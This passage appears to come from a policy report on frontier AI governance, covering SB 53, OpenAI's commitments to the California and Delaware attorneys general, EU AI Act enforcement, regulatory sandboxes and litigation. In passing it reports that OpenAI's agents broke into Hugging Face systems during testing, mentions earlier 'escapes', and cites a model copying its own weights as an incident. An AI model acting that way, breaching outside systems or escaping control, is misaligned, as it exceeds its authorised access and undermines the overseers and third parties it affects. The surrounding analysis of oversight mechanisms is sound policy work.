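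SB 813 was more ambitious. Under its 2025 version, the attorney general would have licensed private bodies to set safety standards and certify AI models against them. Certification was voluntary, but it would have given developers a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill could have let someone other than the developer choose the standards, which SB 53 doesn't do. But it would also have weakened liability, and certifiers competing for customers might have made their standards too easy. OpenAI has backed both the New York and Illinois laws, and calls the general strategy "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that later become a national standard.

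### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

State attorneys general supervise charities, which gave two of them unusual power over OpenAI because a nonprofit controls it. In 2025, OpenAI wanted to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could have objected. In October 2025, each agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments.

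The strongest provision concerns the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets the committee require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The company must also sign a contract with the nonprofit that gives the committee an effective right of approval over safety and security matters. When the corporation's directors decide such matters, they may consider only its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

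If OpenAI took away the committee's power, Bonta could sue the company in San Francisco Superior Court, where both sides agreed to resolve disputes. The agreement sets no fines, so he would have to ask for a court order. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, which makes it much harder to reverse than a safety framework or the powers of Anthropic's Trust over Risk Reports.

The text is less firm about changes short of abolition. OpenAI agreed that the committee "will continue to have" its authority, but in the same paragraph it promised to give Bonta advance notice of any material changes to that authority. OpenAI wouldn't need his consent, but he would have time to object or sue before a change took effect. If he sued, a judge would have to decide how much of the committee's power OpenAI could remove without breaking its promise.

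California also can't use the agreement to halt a model directly. It can require OpenAI to keep a committee with the power to do so, but the committee decides whether to use that power. Bonta could argue that the directors had put profit ahead of the mission, but he would need evidence of their reasons. OpenAI has suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). A director could therefore sincerely defend a risky release as serving the mission.

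The committee has used its authority at least to some extent. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a director of the nonprofit, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had formally requested delays to models twice. He also said that requests for more information had delayed other models and that the company hadn't resisted. Not For Private Gain quotes the testimony and counts it as evidence that OpenAI has complied, but notes that little is known about when or why the committee acted. The committee had much the same authority before the agreements, so the delays don't show that the two states changed anything.

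The power to halt releases would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during testing. The committee's general oversight includes model development, and its right of approval might cover a dangerous test, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract that defines that right. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes.

The committee's independence is also limited. In September 2026, Kolter was the only one of the nonprofit's ten directors who didn't also sit on the corporation's board. The campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members work part-time. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a commitment to have, within a year, at least two directors, including Kolter, who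 serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had until late October to comply and had not yet named the second director.

The California agreement applies only to its two parties, so an outside group would probably have no right to enforce it. A coalition that includes the Economic Security Project's California branch has urged Bonta to revisit the agreement before OpenAI sells shares to the public, but he decides whether to do so.

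## The EU's voluntary code and the regulator behind it

California can penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the developer decides what it requires. The EU's AI Act instead sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties, if necessary by taking a model off the EU market. A separate, voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them.

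### Duties in the Act, methods in the code

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists further duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause harm across the EU. These providers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack, and evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. As passed in 2024, the Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

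A developer can therefore usually tell whether these duties apply to it. It is harder to tell what they require, because a duty to assess and reduce risk doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The code fills in some of this detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from over 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and others, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while the safety and security chapter is only for those whose models have systemic risk.

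In guidelines published the same month, the European Commission (2025) interpreted the EU's duty to report serious incidents as broader than California's. The EU duty covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, such as a model copying its own weights to another computer, even if no one is hurt. Under this interpretation, OpenAI might have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face to EU regulators, although the incident reportedly triggered no disclosure duty in California. But the guidelines don't make clear whether a model's attack on someone else's systems counts.

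### What a signature changes

According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a company that signs the code signals its intent to follow it, and the Commission then concentrates on checking whether it does. A company that hasn't signed must report its measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and explain how they meet the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with those in the code. It also warns non-signatories that they may get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

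The EU plans technical standards for AI, known as harmonised standards, and a company that follows them will be presumed to comply with the Act. Signing the code has a smaller legal advantage. Following it brings no such presumption, so a company could keep every commitment in the code and still lose a case. The Commission must take code commitments into account when it sets a fine, but its guidelines say only that they may reduce the amount.

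The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta, which had announced that it would not sign (Euronews, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025), is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. All three must still obey the Act if they offer their models in the EU.

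### From a question to a fine

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market in August 2025 into compliance, but the most capable models are newer. The Commission's enforcement powers become more severe with each step.

| Step | When the Commission can take it | What the developer must do | Can the developer go to court? |
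|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | When it needs the information to check compliance | Supply the documents by the deadline | Unclear |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | When the information isn't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk | Give access to the model | Yes, against the decision demanding access |
| Measures (Article 93) | When necessary and appropriate; for an order to reduce a risk, only after an evaluation has raised serious concern | Comply with certain duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Yes |
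| Fine (Article 101) | After sending preliminary findings and allowing at least 21 days for a reply | Pay up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, and the court can also raise the fine |

The European Commission's *Article 91* requires a request to state its legal basis, its purpose and the possible fines for a misleading answer. An evaluation is much more intrusive. The Commission's *Article 92* mentions access to source code, and the procedural rules in its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) add model weights and any level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators were doing. Anthropic would find it much harder to withhold its models' architecture from the Commission than from METR's embedded team.

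The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate models, but it has to consider contracts they have had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. That could count against METR and Apollo Research, which know these models well because developers have given them access. Christoph (2026) warns in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

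Article 93 lets the European Commission tell a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly concern documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. Oddly, it doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. To enforce those duties, the Commission would have to evaluate the model and then order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's sale, or impose a fine.

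Before it orders anything, the AI Office may hold talks with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding by decision and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can resolve an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the rules. This procedure is the most direct way for a developer's promise to become a binding decision. The developer could no longer change the promise on its own, and the Commission could reopen the case if the developer broke it.

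The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the developer appears to have broken the Act. But this power appears in the Commission's procedural rules, not in Articles 91 to 93 or 101 of the Act, so a developer might argue that the Commission had given itself a power the legislators never granted.

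Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions before the EU's courts, which can annul them. The European Commission's *Article 101* also lets the courts change the amount of a fine. The earlier steps are harder to contest. In *IBM v Commission* (1981), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company couldn't sue over the Commission's preliminary objections, because they were only a step towards a decision. It would probably treat preliminary findings under the AI Act the same way. It is less clear whether a developer could challenge a request for information, because the developer must answer it but the Act doesn't require the Commission to issue it as a formal decision.

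An order normally remains binding while a developer challenges it in court. A developer challenging a withdrawal order would have to keep its model off the EU market during the case, unless the court suspended the order. The order would apply only in the EU, and the developer could go on training the model and selling it elsewhere.

### The first requests

Before August 2026 the Commission depended on developers' goodwill. In May it welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to its cybersecurity model, but after four or five meetings with Anthropic the two had not yet discussed access, according to CNA's *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cybersecurity model*. In July the Commission still relied on negotiated access, according to Bertuzzi's *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026).

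The Commission used its new powers within four weeks. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a spokesman confirmed on 26 August that it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, which gives the date as 29 August, distinguishes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. The other, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies because they hadn't published the required summaries or joined informal talks. If that account is right, the figure of more than 30 mostly reflects the copyright requests, and the number of developers that had to answer the safety questions isn't public.

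The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, according to the headline of cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Both have signed the code, so signing evidently doesn't spare a company formal questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in an interview that the Commission hadn't asked every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some of them (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)).

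By September the Commission was also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A Commission spokesman said it was high time that developers got those models under control. OpenAI had begun to roll out GPT-6 Astra, despite its Critical rating, about a week after the requests went out. Virkkunen held that a company shouldn't market a system it calls very dangerous, but on 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies and had announced no evaluation, order or fine.

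Ten weeks is too short to show that the Commission is unwilling to act. Christoph points out that when its powers over the largest online platforms took effect in 2023, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. It is also willing to fine large US companies. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under another digital law, according to etailment.

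A lack of staff may be a bigger obstacle. The AI Office had 140 staff in the spring of 2026, 40 of them working on AI safety, Agence Europe reported. Anthropic alone has since moved more than twice that many additional employees to safety projects. Europe's dependence on US models could also discourage use of the strongest power, because withdrawing a model would deprive European companies of the tools they use to find weaknesses in their own software.

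### One document for Brussels and California

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both SB 53 and the code, but the document has different legal roles in California and the EU.

| | For California's SB 53 | For the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the document | The safety framework that the law requires | A public summary of OpenAI's Safety and Security Framework |
| Risks | Catastrophic risks | Systemic risks |
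| Report on each model | Transparency report | Safety and Security Model Report |
| Company responsible | OpenAI OpCo LLC | OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees systemic risk |
| If OpenAI finds it hasn't complied | No procedure given | OpenAI writes and carries out a plan to fix the problem |

OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for each of three risks: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. A model in the top cyber tier, for example, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The document also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which is outside California's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI calls its work on that risk exploratory and has set no tiers for it.

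OpenAI's central promise is not to deploy a model if the risk left after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, relying on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and it doesn't attach particular safeguards to each tier. OpenAI also controls the text. It publishes material changes within 30 days and presents them to the nonprofit's safety committee and the Irish company's board "for oversight", which is weaker than asking for their approval.

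This freedom protects OpenAI less in the EU than in California. Under SB 53, the main question is whether OpenAI followed the framework it published. The Commission can also ask whether that framework was good enough, because the duties in Article 55 stay the same however OpenAI rewrites its document. OpenAI could therefore follow its framework and still break the Act.

### Is the code binding in practice?

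Some of the pressure to follow the code is real, even for developers that don't sign it, because the Commission measures signatories against the code and expects other developers to explain how their own measures compare. Non-signatories also face closer scrutiny, which makes any violation more likely to be detected. A developer with something to hide might therefore sign in the hope of attracting fewer questions.

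The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the code creates no legally binding obligations, and Article 101 doesn't list breaking it as a ground for a fine. To impose a fine, the European Commission has to show that the developer broke the Act itself, withheld information or access, or disobeyed a measure. The guidelines that give the code its special role are weak support, since the Commission calls them "not legally binding" and can revise them, and a court can read the Act differently. Meta's case offers little evidence either way, because the Commission hasn't said whom it questioned, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta has faced more scrutiny than the signatories.

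The code by itself therefore fails the enforcement test, but it could still matter a great deal as evidence. If a developer skipped an evaluation that the code recommends and its rivals carry out, it would struggle to convince a judge that it had properly assessed the risks, as Article 55 requires. The code would then make a vague legal duty much more specific, even for Meta. However, the Commission would first have to bring such a case, and the developer would probably ask the EU's courts to decide how much weight the code deserves.

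## How regulatory sandboxes work and what their decisions bind

A regulatory sandbox admits only firms that apply, whereas the European Commission can investigate a developer without its consent. Much of what the regulator gives firms in a sandbox is advice. The AI Act requires every EU country to have at least one sandbox for AI. Some US states also relax rules that would otherwise hinder the trial. The British government and a US senator have proposed similar schemes.

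### One applicant's route through an EU sandbox

Suppose a ten-person company in Madrid is developing software that ranks job applicants. The AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, so before selling it the company will have to complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets requirements such as those for accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern (2025) expects sandboxes mainly to help companies prepare for such assessments.

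A company must first apply, and under Article 58 of the EU AI Act, the selection criteria must be transparent and fair and the authority must answer within three months. A Commission regulation of November 2026 sets out the details. According to its preamble, reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), authorities should consider how unclear the law is for the product, how much they would learn from the case, and whether the public would benefit. They may also consider how many firms they have the staff to supervise. Small firms have priority and normally pay nothing, while larger ones may have to cover the cost. The Greek news site Newmoney reports that applicants must also show that their product is not yet on the market or has changed substantially since it was.

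Most of the binding duties at this stage fall on the authority. It has to apply the common criteria, and an applicant can see its file, appeal a rejection and learn the reasons for it. The company can still drop its application and prepare for the conformity assessment alone. The job candidates the software will rank have no part in the decision.

If the authority accepts the company, the two agree on a sandbox plan, including the test methods and a time limit. The EU AI Act's *Chapter VI*, as amended in July 2026, also requires them to ensure that "appropriate safeguards are in place". The main penalty for departing from the plan is that the company loses its protection from fines, even though the plan looks like a contract.

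A sandbox plan doesn't remove the rights of people outside the agreement. For example, the company might want to train its recruitment software on old job applications that people submitted for other reasons. Article 59 of the EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, allows this kind of reuse of personal data in a sandbox only for certain public purposes, such as health, energy and transport safety. The developer must keep the data in an isolated environment and delete it at the end. Recruitment is not one of the permitted purposes, so the company would need another legal basis under data protection law.

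### Testing, suspension and fines

During the trial, the authority advises the company and supervises its tests. The tests may involve real employers and job applicants if the authority and the company have agreed on specific safeguards. Because the software processes personal data, the data protection authority must be involved too.

Suppose the tests show that the software gives lower scores to women who have taken maternity leave. Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires adequate mitigation of any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If no effective mitigation is possible, the authority can temporarily or permanently suspend the tests or the company's participation, and must inform the AI Office if it does. The authority doesn't need the company's consent, so suspension is the clearest example of a binding decision in an EU sandbox.

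However, the suspension applies only to the trial. The AI Act mostly doesn't cover development and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, so the company could keep working on the software in its own office. If it later tried to sell a discriminatory product, the authorities could use their ordinary powers, which joining a sandbox doesn't reduce.

A company that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined for breaking the AI Act. This protection extends to other laws, such as those on data protection, only if the authority responsible for them actively supervised the trial and gave guidance on compliance. The company remains liable for damage the experiment does to other people, so a job applicant who lost a post because of the software could still sue, even if the company had followed every instruction.

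In the earlier condition for keeping a costly rule, a sandbox sets *F*, the fine, to zero for a cooperative company. The company may still face *L*, the loss from other orders, and claims for damages. Waiving the fine makes sense if the main obstacle is honest uncertainty about the law, since a company that fears a fine for every mistake will be reluctant to show its product to the regulator.

Researchers disagree about whether an EU sandbox can suspend a duty altogether. Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) write in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* that authorities may grant temporary derogations, for example from duties to keep documents or logs. Ahern holds that authorities cannot relax the rules, and counts this as one reason firms may stay away. The amended Article 57 is closer to Ahern's reading. It protects participants from fines and requires authorities to use their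 discretion to support innovation, but it contains no general power to waive a duty. A lenient authority could still use that discretion to ask very little of participants.

### What the exit report is worth

At the end, the authority must provide an exit report. The company can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed successfully. It can use both documents in its conformity assessment.

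Market authorities and notified bodies, the independent organisations that check some high-risk products, must take the documents "positively into account" to speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent". According to the regulation's preamble, leaving a sandbox doesn't count as approval to sell the product and creates no presumption that it complies with the Act. The developer of recruitment software assesses its own product, without a notified body. But a market authority could later accept that the company had tested for bias properly and still find the software too inaccurate.

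A company can get a stronger legal benefit than the exit report offers by following the EU's planned technical standards, which create a presumption of conformity, so Ahern expects some firms to prefer that route. The report's limited legal effect is probably good for the public, because if it amounted to approval, an authority that had spent a year advising a company would in effect be certifying its own advice.

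The Commission and the European AI Board, which represents the member states, can read the report only if the company agrees, and it can be published only if both the company and the authority explicitly agree. Job applicants and rival firms might therefore not find out what the tests on the recruitment software showed. Each authority must publish at least a summary of its annual report, which covers incidents and lessons learned, but the summary need not identify the product.

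### Why most countries don't yet need to have one

The original AI Act required every EU country to have a working sandbox by 2 August 2026. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026), which takes its figures from the European Parliament's researchers, reports that by August 2025 only Spain had one running. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had communicated no plans.

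One reason was that the Commission had not issued the common rules. It published a draft in December 2025, but in April 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) noted that countries still had to design their sandboxes and train staff without the final version. The EU then moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027 in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. These took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). The Commission adopted the final rules, Implementing Regulation 2026/2487, on 10 November, three months after the original deadline.

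The regulation applies to every sandbox under the AI Act and requires authorities to use the same criteria and document templates. A country can meet its obligation by joining another country's sandbox if its own firms get equivalent access.

The new timetable is tight for applicants. The Omnibus also postponed the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). A company that applies to a new sandbox on 2 August 2027 might wait until 2 November for an answer. If it then spent three months in the sandbox, which is a short stay, it would leave two months after the duties began to apply. The sandbox's protection from fines under those duties does little for a company that enters early, because the company can't be fined under them until they apply.

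### Could a frontier model enter?

The national sandboxes are poorly suited to frontier risk. They test AI systems, meaning finished products such as recruitment software, while the AI Office oversees the underlying general-purpose models. Participation is also voluntary, so a developer that considered its new model dangerous could choose not to apply.

The Omnibus made one route more plausible by allowing the AI Office to set up an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises directly. These are systems made by the same company as their underlying model, plus those built into the largest online platforms and search engines, according to *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* in the Brussels Times. ChatGPT would fit the first description. But the AI Office doesn't have to create this sandbox, and if it does, small and medium-sized firms will have priority.

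If OpenAI entered a sandbox with a new agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, the sandbox plan could require tests of whether the agent stayed within the limits its users had set. The AI Office could suspend the trial if it didn't. This would cover loss of control, one of the three frontier risks, and could do so before release. But OpenAI could still keep training the model behind the agent and using it internally, unless the AI Office acted under its separate powers over models.

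The protection from fines might also be worth less to OpenAI than to a start-up. Article 57 keeps both "providers and prospective providers" liable for damage, but its protection from fines depends on the conduct of "prospective providers". OpenAI already provides ChatGPT, so it might have to argue that it was only a prospective provider of the new agent. It is also unclear whether the protection covers the duties on the underlying model, which have a separate system of fines under the Act. OpenAI would be showing an unreleased product to the authority that can fine it, without knowing how far it was protected.

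No frontier developer appears to have entered an AI Act sandbox yet. The closest case elsewhere may be the Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox, which Singapore's media and technology regulator launched in October 2023. Participants including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft helped develop common ways of testing language models. This work could improve the evidence on frontier risk, but the scheme did not relax any rules or give the regulator a say over releases.

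### Sandboxes that waive rules

The Utah and Texas laws, the US bill and the British plan differ mainly in who can override whom. The table gives the terms of the two state laws as passed, the bill as introduced in September 2025, and the plan as the British government published it for comment that October.

| Scheme | Who grants relief | What they can relax | For how long | Who can end it early |
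|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's learning laboratory | The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, by agreement with the agencies concerned | Penalties, for example through lower fines or time to correct a violation | 12 months, with one extension of up to 12 more | The office |
| Texas's sandbox programme | The Department of Information Resources and each agency whose rules are involved | State laws and regulations, apart from the bans on certain uses of AI in the same law | Up to 36 months, or longer for good cause | The department, which can act on advice from an agency or the state's AI council |
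| The SANDBOX Act, a bill by Senator Ted Cruz | Federal agencies, though the White House science office could overrule a refusal | Federal regulations | Two years, renewable up to four times | The federal government, if the firm breaks the terms |
| The UK's proposed AI Growth Lab | Ministers or regulators, depending on the design chosen | Rules that block a trial, but not consumer protection, safety, fundamental rights, workers' protections or intellectual property | A limited period | Whoever supervises the trial |

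Under Utah's agreements, a waiver can come with new duties. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement allowing an AI system from Doctronic, a health company, to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor deciding each case. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. The state waived part of the general rule that a licensed professional must make the decision, and imposed this much more specific rule instead. If Doctronic broke the new rule, the state could end the agreement, and the general rule would again apply in full.

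The protection in Texas is broader. While a firm is testing its system in the sandbox, the attorney general can't bring a case against it over a waived rule, and agencies can't fine it or revoke its licence for breaking that rule. The waiver binds the authorities more than the firm, but the firm must send the department quarterly reports and can lose its place if its system poses an undue risk to public safety or breaks a federal law. Neither state can waive federal law or another state's laws, so a developer can't use a Texas waiver to escape California's SB 53.

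Under Cruz's bill, a firm would ask the White House science office for a waiver, and the office would pass the request to the agencies responsible. They would have 90 days to decide, and an agency that didn't respond would be treated as having no objection. If an agency refused because it considered a trial unsafe, the firm could appeal to the director of the science office, who answers to the president, so a refusal would be easier to reverse than an approval. With all four renewals, a waiver could last ten years.

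The British plan sets firmer limits on which rules ministers or regulators could relax. The government suggested that they license each trial, stop it at once if the firm broke the terms or an unacceptable risk emerged, and possibly fine the firm. That would give a UK regulator a direct power to halt an AI trial, which the AI Security Institute lacks. But the power would apply only to developers that had asked for a waiver.

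The EU is also becoming more open to waivers outside the AI Act. On 4 December 2026 the member states agreed on a non-binding recommendation on sandboxes in general, under which firms may get temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements (The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*). The recommendation also calls for procedures to stop experiments that fail or could cause harm. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes the Commission's proposal for the recommendation as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

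Waivers can do little about frontier risk because there are few rules to waive. No federal regulation forbids OpenAI or Anthropic from training a more capable model. A scheme like Cruz's could still affect frontier risk by exempting products built on frontier models from rules in areas such as medical devices or financial advice. It might matter more if Congress passed binding safety rules and the waiver power covered them.

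### Funding

The best evidence on what sandboxes achieve comes from finance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016 and admitted companies with new financial technology in successive cohorts. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper by Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), uses this staggered entry to compare changes in how much capital firms raised after entering with changes over the same period at firms that had not entered, including some that entered later.

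Firms that entered the sandbox raised about 15% more capital afterwards than the comparison firms. Their probability of raising any capital rose by about 50% in relative terms, so a firm with a 10% chance of raising money in a given quarter would have had a 15% chance after entering. A later version of the study, published in 2024, also found that participants were more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

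Comparing early with later entrants is better than comparing participants with the whole industry, because the regulator had judged both groups good enough to admit. Still, firms that were ready sooner may also have been more attractive to investors at that point. Cornelli and colleagues think the sandbox helped by giving investors better information about the firms and by reducing regulatory costs and uncertainty. Both explanations fit small, unfamiliar companies much better than they fit OpenAI, which investors already know well.

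More investment also isn't evidence of less risk, because the figures don't show why investors put more money into a participant. Its product might have become safer, investors might have learned that it was already safe, or they might have thought the regulator would be reluctant to act against a firm it had helped.

### Compliance and later rules

Much less is known about whether firms obey the law better after going through a sandbox. Ahern reports that there is little empirical research on how well sandboxes work, and cites World Bank work in which policymakers gave mixed accounts of whether sandboxes had increased competition. The same work found that sandboxes are expensive to run for the number of firms they help. An innovation hub, where a regulator answers firms' questions, can reach many more.

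The only substantial AI Act trial so far was in Spain. Its sandbox took in 12 high-risk systems, and in December 2025 the Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA, published guidelines that drew on the experience (European Parliamentary Research Service (2026)). The guidelines are useful because firms that never took part can read them, but they don't show whether the 12 systems became safer or whether their developers would have met the requirements anyway. Researchers would need to follow both participants and similar applicants that missed a place, then compare how often each group had a product rejected, recalled or penalised. Even if the data existed, 12 systems would be too few for a reliable comparison.

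Sandboxes can lead to binding rules. Utah's sandbox led to a 2025 law on mental-health chatbots, which requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI system and forbids them to sell users' identifiable health information. In some cases, the law also gives a defence to a company that has filed a detailed safety policy with the state and followed it. The issue moved from a voluntary programme to binding duties in about a year.

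It is only one example, and the subject made it easier because the product was already on sale, the people at risk were easy to identify, and a state legislature could regulate it without affecting the whole industry. None of this holds for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. The law also gives a defence to companies with a filed policy, which means that, as under SB 53, the company writes part of the standard it must meet.

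Lessons from sandbox trials can also lead to fewer rules. Under Cruz's bill, the White House science office would have to report to Congress on which regulations to change or repeal in light of the trials. That could remove rules that serve no purpose, but a trial without an accident is weak evidence that a rule against rare accidents is unnecessary. If a product causes a disaster once in 10,000 uses on average, a trial of 1,000 uses has about a 90% chance of ending without one.

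### Learning, capture and uneven standards

Defenders of sandboxes argue that regulators can't write good rules for products they have never handled, and that working with a developer for months shows them test results, design choices and mistakes that would never appear in a consultation response. Ahern notes that sandboxes may help supervisors assess risks better and can reveal whether existing rules need updating. This addresses one side of the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe, because a small trial produces evidence before regulators have to set a general rule.

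However, continual learning can make regulation less stable. *Testbed Europe* (2026), on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, makes this argument about the whole AI Act, which it describes as a space for perpetual experimentation. The postponements of 2026 support the argument. Member states gave final approval to the Omnibus only on 29 June, according to Shaping Tomorrow. Until then, a firm hiring compliance staff for 2 August could not be certain it would get another 16 months. Rules that change whenever the regulator learns something do poorly on the reversal test, even when the changes are improvements.

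The more serious worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it is supposed to control. A sandbox creates some of the conditions for capture, because the authority chooses the participants, advises them, has a reputation that depends on their success and then decides whether to stop them. Under Article 57, authorities are to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation", and preventing harm is not among the five aims it lists for sandboxes. Ahern describes a similar tension in finance, where regulators promoted new products while also being responsible for limiting their risks.

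A company can capture the authority supervising its sandbox trial without corrupting anyone. In the Madrid example, the official who recommended a particular test for bias would have to admit that her advice was wrong in order to suspend the trial for failing to prevent bias. The company also has a reason to steer the authority towards guidance that suits its own product, and its competitors don't take part in the discussions. The Commission's regulation addresses some of these problems with common selection criteria, a right of appeal and the possibility of an independent evaluation. It also encourages authorities to involve civil society organisations, but it doesn't give those organisations a veto or a right to see the exit report.

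The European Parliamentary Research Service warns that unequal resources between countries could lead firms to deliberately choose less stringent sandboxes, which Ahern calls sandbox arbitrage. Article 58 may make this more tempting because it requires participation in any country's sandbox to carry the same legal effects across the EU. A company could in principle go through the most lenient sandbox and present its exit report to a notified body in the strictest country.

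The low legal value of that report limits the damage, since the notified body must consider it but can reach its own conclusion. The common templates should also help, because officials elsewhere will be able to compare what each authority tested. Whether the templates discourage arbitrage depends on how strictly authorities apply them, and it is too early to judge that because the regulation was adopted only in November 2026.

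An authority that never suspends a trial may have chosen its participants well, or it may be unwilling to act. Its annual reports should help outsiders tell which, because they have to cover incidents as well as results. If a sandbox opens at the August 2027 deadline, its first report will come no earlier than August 2028.

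## Lawsuits over past harm, and how they end

A company remains liable for the damage its product does to other people, even if it has joined a regulatory sandbox. Anyone harmed can ask a court to make the company pay, and sometimes to make it change the product, and the court can order either without the company's consent. But many civil cases end before anyone decides whether the defendant did wrong, and the best-known cases against AI developers have so far ended this way.

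### Where a civil case can stop

A US civil case can end at any of these stages. The parties can settle at any time, even during an appeal.

| Stage | Question | If the case ends there |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Does the plaintiff have a real injury, or face an imminent one, that a court can remedy? | Someone with a clearer injury can still sue |
| Jurisdiction | Does this court have power over the defendant and this kind of dispute? | The plaintiff can often try another court |
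| Time limit | Did the plaintiff sue soon enough? | The plaintiff loses the claim for good |
| Motion to dismiss | Would the law give the plaintiff a remedy if everything in the complaint were true? | The plaintiff loses, unless the judge allows a rewritten complaint |
| Summary judgment | Do the parties disagree about any fact that matters? | One side wins without a trial |
| Settlement | What will each side accept? | The parties have a contract, and the court may never rule on the law |
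| Verdict and judgment | Who is right on the evidence? | The loser must pay or obey, unless a court suspends the order |
| Appeal | Did the trial court make a serious error? | The judgment stands, changes or goes back for another trial |

A trial court's judgment binds the parties but sets no precedent, so another judge can rule differently. A published appeals court ruling binds the trial courts below it. A company that loses on an issue at trial may be unable to contest it against the next plaintiff, but a new plaintiff isn't bound by an earlier plaintiff's loss. OpenAI could therefore win one suit and face the same argument in another.

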